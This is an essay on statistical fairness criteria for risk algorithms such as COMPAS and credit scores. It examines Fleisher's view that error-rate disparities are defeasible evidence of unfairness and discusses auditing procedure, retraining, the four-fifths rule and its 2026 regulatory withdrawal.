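The verdicts on the credit score and COMPAS are not obviously consistent. Different base rates undercut the credit score's gap as evidence of unfairness. But base rates also differed in Broward County, and COMPAS was roughly calibrated, so the same reasoning seems to undercut its gap as well. If so, the COMPAS gap is not evidence of unfairness and cannot outweigh any evidence that COMPAS is fair.

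Fleisher also answers the impossibility results by arguing that one of the conditions that make the criteria conflict may itself be unfair. If a calibrated score cannot be made to satisfy FPR parity, this is evidence that the base rates differ. For COMPAS, he regards the difference in rearrest rates as evidence of past and perhaps continuing injustice. He attributes the difference to oppressive social structures, probably including both unequal economic opportunities and biased arrests. He would expect a fair risk score to satisfy both criteria in a just society.

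The same could be true of loans. If redlining and workplace discrimination help explain why two groups repay at different rates, then a just society would not have that difference either, and the gap in the credit score would also be a sign of injustice.

Whether the verdicts are consistent depends on what the gap is meant to be evidence of. If the hypothesis is that the algorithm itself treats one group unfairly, given the population it scores, known differences in base rates undercut the evidence in both cases, because they make a gap likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is that the wider social system is unfair, the gap is evidence in both cases, because injustice makes unequal base rates, and therefore a gap, more likely. Fleisher gets different verdicts because he asks about the algorithm in the credit case and about the criminal justice system in the COMPAS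 case. His definition mentions only "an algorithmic system", but he introduces it by saying the criteria can also be evidence about a broader social system that includes the algorithm.

Even as evidence about society, the gap adds little to what an auditor already has. To calculate a false positive rate, the auditor must know who has the predicted property and who lacks it, and can calculate the base rates directly from the same records.

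Fleisher could defend the different verdicts by pointing to how people use the two scores. Borrowers consult the credit score for their own purposes, while courts can use COMPAS to detain people. Perhaps a fair court must protect defendants from the effects of unequal base rates in a way that a tool for borrowers need not. This is plausible, but then the cases differ because of a moral judgement about detention, which someone has to defend on other grounds.

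Hedden would distinguish the two hypotheses. He argues that an algorithm may be fair even when its use has unjust effects, because the fault may lie in society, in the decisions people base on its predictions, or in side effects such as reinforced stereotypes. He compares this to congestion pricing, which charges people to drive in a city at rush hour and takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city need not scrap the charge or exempt poor drivers if the government can cut their income tax instead. He grants that such remedies are sometimes politically impossible, and that there can then be good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

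Fleisher thinks it is a mistake to look for "intrinsic" bias in a morally neutral sense, and cites the case of the counselling vouchers. But Hedden can agree that fairness in this case depends on what officials do with the predictions, and still say that detaining people would be unfair but the predictions would not. Fleisher allows people who prefer such distinctions to combine them with the evidence account. They have good reason to, since evidence about an algorithm calls for different remedies from evidence about a society.

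We still have to consider society when we judge an algorithm. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare two systems that send police patrols to the same neighbourhoods. One relies on historical crime data, and the other on cameras spread evenly across the city, which record crimes as they happen. Both lead to more false positives in minority neighbourhoods. Yet the system based on historical data seems less fair, even if the police adjust it until its false positive rate matches that of the cameras.

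They explain the difference by asking whether the evidence would still indicate where crime is happening if the relevant injustices had never occurred. Camera footage would, but past crime locations mostly would not, because segregation and disinvestment concentrated crime in those places. Records from a nightlife district or a busy station might still be useful. When evidence fails this test, they recommend more caution in using it for punitive purposes. If they are right, social injustice can affect the fairness of a particular algorithm, as Fleisher believes, but the error rates alone may not show which of two algorithms it affects.

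### Earlier evidential readings

Before Fleisher, Hedden conceded that violating any of the criteria he rejects may provide some prima facie evidence of unfairness, for instance by suggesting that an algorithm relies on group membership or a proxy for it. The strength of this evidence would depend on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. Fleisher also treats violations of calibration as evidence, and he makes this evidential role the main reason for using any of the criteria.

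The legal scholar Deborah Hellman comes closer to Fleisher's view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. Whether a score is equally predictive for both groups bears on what to believe about a person with that score, while error rates bear on what to do, because they depend on how we weigh the harm of one kind of mistake against the other. Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. On ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants.

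Such a difference can look like a double standard. Hellman imagines a jury that needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict a white defendant but convicts a black defendant if guilt is more likely than not. The ratio of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals would then differ by race. But this ratio, like the false positive rate, can also differ when everyone faces the same standard, because the base rates differ. She therefore holds that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not constitute it.

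Hellman thinks that unequal ratios between groups with a history of mistreatment give us a moral reason to check the data more carefully, since arrest records reflect policing as well as crime. They also give us a moral reason to hesitate before using even accurate data, which may "compound" an earlier injustice. For example, if black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving early predicts reoffending, then anyone who relies on a score based on schooling uses past unfairness to justify treating them worse now. The gap in ratios can therefore matter even to someone who already knows the base rates, because it shows how the difference in base rates affects people, and so how important it is to get the data right.

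Fleisher says that Hellman treats calibration as evidence about individuals and error rates as evidence about what we ought to do, whereas he treats all the criteria as evidence about fairness. This understates their agreement, since Hellman says outright that unequal error ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness. The main difference is that Fleisher's account also covers calibration and the other criteria.

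Others take similar positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) hold that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat unequal error ratios as prima facie evidence of failing to do so. *Causal Humility* (2026) is more cautious and describes a statistical disparity as evidence of a difference that still needs interpretation. Fleisher's critics could accept this weaker claim without agreeing that the disparity is evidence of unfairness.

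### Compatibility with theories of fairness

Unlike most forms of contextualism, the evidence account does not require that there be several kinds of fairness. Suppose that fairness is always equality of opportunity. Fleisher argues that this principle might require lenders to give all applicants equally good information, in which case calibration is evidence that they comply. He argues that it might also require courts to spread the risk of harm equally among defendants who will not reoffend, in which case FPR parity is the relevant evidence. The account is also compatible with contractualism, on which treatment is fair only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that permits it, and with theories that recognize more than one kind of fairness.

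It is compatible with many views of fairness because it doesn't specify what fairness is. Anyone who uses it therefore needs a separate view of what fairness is, at least in the case at hand, before deciding what results a fair system would produce.

Fleisher also says that the account can easily accommodate individual fairness and counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same result if they had belonged to another group. Violations of these criteria can be evidence of unfairness, but it is less clear that they are only evidence. Di Bello and colleagues say the trial with the biased jury is unfair partly because each black defendant would have been treated differently if white, which seems to make the violation of counterfactual fairness part of the wrong itself.

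### The contributory view

The same question arises about group criteria. On the contributory view, satisfying a criterion makes a system somewhat fairer and violating it makes the system somewhat less fair, though other considerations can outweigh these effects. This view handles many of the counterexamples as well as the evidence account does, because it allows a system to be fair overall despite unequal error rates that count against it.

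Fleisher objects that frequencies are poorly suited to explaining what is wrong with a biased system. The same distribution of results can come from deliberate discrimination, negligence or an innocent process. He thinks discrimination, equal respect and democratic legitimacy are what matter morally, and that frequencies only indicate whether something has gone wrong with these. In a footnote he mentions a theory on which a reason to do something simply is evidence that one ought to do it. If that theory were correct, the contributory view and the evidence account would be essentially the same. Many philosophers reject the theory because they think reasons should explain why an action is right.

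Fleisher's objection fits poorly with his own example of equality of opportunity. If fairness requires courts to spread the risk of being wrongly flagged equally among defendants who will not reoffend, then unequal false positive rates are very close to being the unfairness itself.

Hedden argues more directly that if the coin algorithm is perfectly fair, and not just fair on balance, then its unequal error rates do not make it even slightly unfair. But the coin case is not evidence against a view that applies only to groups such as races and sexes. The voucher case is a better test because it involves men and women. Fleisher calls that case perfectly fair too, but his reason is that reaching more men matters more than their high false positive rate. Someone who holds the contributory view could give the same reason.

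So neither argument rules out a contributory view limited to certain groups and uses. The choice between the views matters in practice. If unequal false positive rates are part of what makes a system unfair, equalizing them always removes some unfairness, whatever else it does, but if they are only evidence of unfairness, equalizing them may remove none.

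## What the argument changes for auditing and retraining

If unequal error rates are only evidence of unfairness, an auditor who finds them still has to explain them before reaching a verdict, and Fleisher offers a procedure for doing so. Fleisher also warns developers that they need the same explanation before trying to equalize the rates.

### An audit in steps

The aid programme that helps children stay in school can illustrate the procedure.

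1. Name the moral reasons at stake. The money is for students who would otherwise drop out, so need should decide who gets it.
2. Gather the social and causal facts, such as how many students in each group drop out without help and how the school recorded this.
3. Work out what a fair system's results would look like, given those reasons and facts. If need is similar in both groups, a fair system should have roughly equal false positive rates.
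4. Compare the actual results with this expectation.
5. If they differ, look for defeaters, such as a policy of directing aid to black students to redress past wrongs.

The last step comes from Fleisher's discussion of defeat, and the others come from his summary of the procedure. He points out that a surprising result may mean the auditor has misunderstood the facts, rather than that the school has ignored a moral reason. For example, need may never have been similar in the two groups.

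The expected result is sometimes a disparity. In the earlier table of two groups of 1,000, an auditor who knew how many people received each score would expect false positive rates of 20% and 5.9%. Equal rates would be surprising and would suggest that someone had adjusted the flags.

Fleisher does not say when the auditor should settle on an expectation, but it has to happen before the auditor sees the results, because almost any gap looks reasonable to someone who can choose the facts and moral reasons afterwards.

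### Misleading gaps and misleading parity

An auditor estimates how often a system tends to err from its errors in one sample, so a gap between groups can arise by chance. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, criticize audits that compare a disparity with a fixed threshold, however small the group. They test whether sampling noise could plausibly explain the disparity, using a standard large-sample test when the counts are large enough and a Bayesian method otherwise.

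Their results for demographic parity show that the test can miss large disadvantages in small groups. If a system turns down half of all applicants, it must turn down at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the test detects a disadvantage. If it turns down 90% of all applicants, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group smaller than 35, even if the system turns down every member. Testing false positive rates requires even larger groups, because only people who lack the predicted property count towards those rates.

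The gap between COMPAS's false positive rates for black and white defendants is too large to be explained by sampling error. Among the 1,795 black and 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest, the gap was 21.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Statistical significance shows only that chance probably did not produce a gap, and in a large enough sample even a trivial gap will be significant. Ferrara and colleagues' algorithm labels a significant gap a "fairness violation". On the evidence account, that label is premature because the gap may have an innocent cause.

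Auditors who look at combinations of characteristics soon have too little data on each group. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues count 2,592 groups from six characteristics, including ethnic background (nine categories) and nationality or locality (twelve), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). If an auditor tested each group at the usual 5% level, about 130 would show a statistically significant disparity by chance even if the system treated them all alike.

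A poor measure of the outcome can also mislead an auditor. Suppose that 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 go on to offend, and a system flags all of them and no one else. Police arrest 300 of the offenders in the first group but only 200 in the second. An auditor who relies on arrest records will conclude that the system wrongly flagged 100 of the 700 people without an arrest in the first group (14%) and 200 of 800 in the second (25%). In this case, the arrest records make the more heavily policed group look better treated. In practice, police also arrest innocent people, and developers may train the system on the same records, so either group can look better treated than it is.

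Error rates can also differ for the innocent reason that one group contains more borderline cases, as happened with the two rooms in Hedden's coin example. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he connects this to what researchers call infra-marginality. On the view he describes, a fair system treats marginal cases alike, so the least suspicious black person it flags should be as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. Error rates don't measure this, because they also depend on people far from the cut-off.

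An auditor could try to compare the cut-offs directly, but Hedden notes that people disagree about which facts should count towards suspicion, and therefore about who is a marginal case. He also expects real groups with equal base rates to have at least similar distributions of risk. If he is right, an auditor who finds a large gap between such groups should not be quick to attribute it to borderline cases.

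Equal rates can also mislead. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. To detect this, he and his co-authors estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then train a second program to predict people's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara takes this as proof that the original model treats the groups differently.

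The coin example suggests that this is too strong. In that example, the label is the only feature and no label occurs in both rooms, so the second program could identify everyone's room from the label's contribution, even though the algorithm applies the same rule to everyone. The test is useful, but its result is also defeasible evidence.

### Retraining and news management

Fleisher trusts the criteria less as constraints on training because changing the evidence of a problem need not change the problem. He calls changing only the evidence "news management", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. He illustrates it with a joke from Terry Pratchett's novel *Men at Arms*, in which "retrophrenologists" hit people on the head with hammers to make their skulls the shape of a more intelligent person's. Even if phrenology were true, reshaping people's skulls would not make them cleverer.

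Fleisher's main example is COMPAS. A developer could equalize the tool's false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores. On ProPublica's counts, the tool would have to wrongly flag about 318 more white defendants, and it would still wrongly flag the same 805 black defendants.

The two-group table shows the same thing. Flagging 120 of group B's low scorers at random would raise group B's false positive rate to match group A's by wrongly flagging 96 more people. It would also correctly flag 24 people who have the predicted property, but nobody in group A would be better off.

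If finding 24 more people with the property is worth 96 false alarms, then flagging group A's low scorers would be equally worthwhile, because they also have a 20% chance of having the property. But flagging them too would reopen the gap.

Levelling down means achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Fleisher cites cases from Robert Long, and from Corbett-Davies and Goel, in which a developer makes a risk score less accurate for a protected group to equalize false positive rates. Members of that group then face a greater risk of error and can reasonably complain. Long takes such cases as reasons to doubt that parity in these rates is a useful criterion. Fleisher thinks they show only that forcing the rates to match can be the wrong response to a gap, which may still be good evidence of unfairness.

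However, the developer could equalize the rates without levelling down, by removing the flag from 353 of group A's 500 high scorers, chosen at random. This would lower the group's rate to 5.9% and spare about 71 people a false flag, but it would also miss 282 more people who have the property. If a flag means detention, being spared matters a great deal to those 71 people. Missing the other 282 may be too harmful to justify the change, but the change is more than news management, since Fleisher himself counts the burden on black defendants as part of what makes the use of COMPAS unfair. His objection therefore applies only to some ways of satisfying a criterion.

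Using a criterion as a constraint also weakens it as evidence. If a developer forces every system to satisfy FPR parity, fair and unfair systems will both satisfy it, and

P(parity | fair) ≈ P(parity | unfair) ≈ 1

so finding parity tells an auditor almost nothing. Fleisher does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the comparison of probabilities on which the evidence account depends. Auditors should therefore ask which criteria a developer trained for, and rely more on others.

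A developer can improve the score on some measures by leaving members of a group out of the data. Himmelreich and colleagues criticize one such measure, which multiplies a group's disparity by its share of the data. Suppose a system is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group, a disparity of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the measure is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the measure becomes 0.14, although the system treats the group the same as before.

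Enforcing a criterion can sometimes help. Fleisher's example is a risk score that violates group calibration because of biased training data, where the system itself creates the main harm. Suppose a college's scores understate black applicants' chances of graduating. The harm is that the admissions committee underestimates those applicants, and calibrating the scores would stop this. The biased data would remain, so Fleisher cannot mean that an intervention must remove every earlier cause when he says it must change "the underlying causes of unfairness". But he thinks calibration would make things worse if the college had adjusted the scores for affirmative action.

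### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long tested their hiring with the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 80% is a warning sign. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%. Some writers, including Ferrara and colleagues, misdescribe the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between the rates. An employer who hired 5% of men and 2% of women would meet that limit, but the ratio would be only 40%.

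The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines treat a low ratio as evidence of adverse impact, and describe how employers can show that a test with this impact is still job-related and necessary for the business. The rule fits the evidence account well when used this way, because a low ratio starts an inquiry into what the test measures.

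Software developers often treat the four-fifths rule as a test of legality. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, object that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that even as a way to pick out practices for scrutiny, it flags some it shouldn't and misses others it should flag. For example, an employer who hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women fails the test, although hiring one more woman would make the rates equal. An employer who hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes because the women's hiring rate is 82% of the men's, although the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Raghavan and Kim also see problems with using such a test as a training target, including that developers can game it.

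The guidelines lost much of their official support in 2026. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, a Justice Department opinion in June concluded that they conflict with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The federal government's personnel office dropped them from its rules on July 31. The trade publication HR Daily Advisor reports that the Labor Department has also rescinded its regulations that adopted them, effective October 26.

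The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to follow. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission's proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the commission had not yet issued a final rule.

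Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Act itself protects workers from practices with an unjustified disparate impact, including the use of AI. Employers therefore cannot assume that a hiring tool is lawful because it passes the four-fifths test, or because the agencies have abandoned that test.

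### Data and institutions

One challenge to auditing by statistics is that error rates may not reveal everything that matters to fairness. Police patrols guided by historical crime data seem less fair than patrols guided by evenly spread cameras, even when the false positive rates match. Loi and colleagues conclude from this that purely statistical criteria of fairness are inadequate.

Fleisher can accept this, since on his view two systems with the same statistics may differ in fairness. The origin of the data is one of the facts his auditor gathers in the second step. But in this case only that fact distinguishes the two systems, so an auditor who waits to find a gap in error rates before checking it would miss the problem.

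Narayanan makes a broader challenge, arguing that bias audits draw attention away from whether a system works, whether people can appeal its decisions, and what institutions do with it. Companies that sell automated hiring tools advertise that they have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its tool predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one tool that scores video interviews found that digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a video greatly raised its score. Narayanan has called such products "elaborate random number generators". A tool that chose at random would satisfy both demographic parity and FPR parity on average.

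People who use a system can also create a disparity that its scores do not show. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where a risk assessment tool benefited white defendants more than black ones. The researchers traced this to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

Fleisher can reply that an auditor may apply the criteria to judges' decisions as well as to scores, because his account also covers the social system around an algorithm. Decisions are harder to audit than scores, since nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have offended if released. Auditing them also would not answer Narayanan's question of whether it would be just to detain people for crimes they might commit even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. Fleisher does not claim that the criteria can settle such questions,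 and he says they are very far from providing everything that fair decisions require.

Fleisher and Narayanan agree more than the title of Narayanan's essay suggests. Narayanan recalls that an earlier book he co-wrote called fairness metrics "at best diagnostics" that developers should never treat as constraints. This position is close to Fleisher's evidence account but stricter about training, since Fleisher allows that enforcing calibration sometimes helps. They differ more over how much the diagnostics reveal. If an algorithm's statistics are as loosely connected to what happens to people as Narayanan believes, they are weak evidence. Such a loose connection seems plausible where judges can ignore a score, but much less so where a classifier's output automatically decides who gets a loan.

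### Thresholds, weights and authority

Fleisher does not say how large a gap must be before an auditor should act. Statistical tests do not settle this either, because someone has to decide where the burden of proof lies. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who considers a system fair until the data show that it falls below a minimum standard for at least one group, and a "pessimist", who considers it unfair until the data show that it meets the standard for every group.

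Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy, and a system is right about 36 of the 50 people in a group, or 72%. With the margin of error that Himmelreich and colleagues use, its true accuracy for the group could be from about 62% to 82%. Given the same evidence, the optimist passes the system because it may meet the standard, while the pessimist fails it because it may not. The choice between them should depend on what is at stake, and the case for the pessimist is stronger when a mistake could put someone in jail.

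Fleisher also gives no general method for weighing conflicting results. In the COMPAS case, he relies on a judgement that the considerations behind FPR parity matter more than those behind calibration. An auditor in another field would have to make a new one.

Fleisher leaves open who should make these judgements, although he mentions the background knowledge of developers, experts and stakeholders. Narayanan raises the same question about Amazon, which in 2016 offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods that it said it had chosen for efficiency and cost. White residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in those neighbourhoods. Narayanan argues that how far Amazon should go to make up for the history behind that disparity is a matter for democratic politics, not for scholars.

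A company that audits its own product can choose moral reasons and expectations that it already knows the product will meet. If it had to publish them before the test, the people the system classifies could at least challenge them before anyone knew the results.
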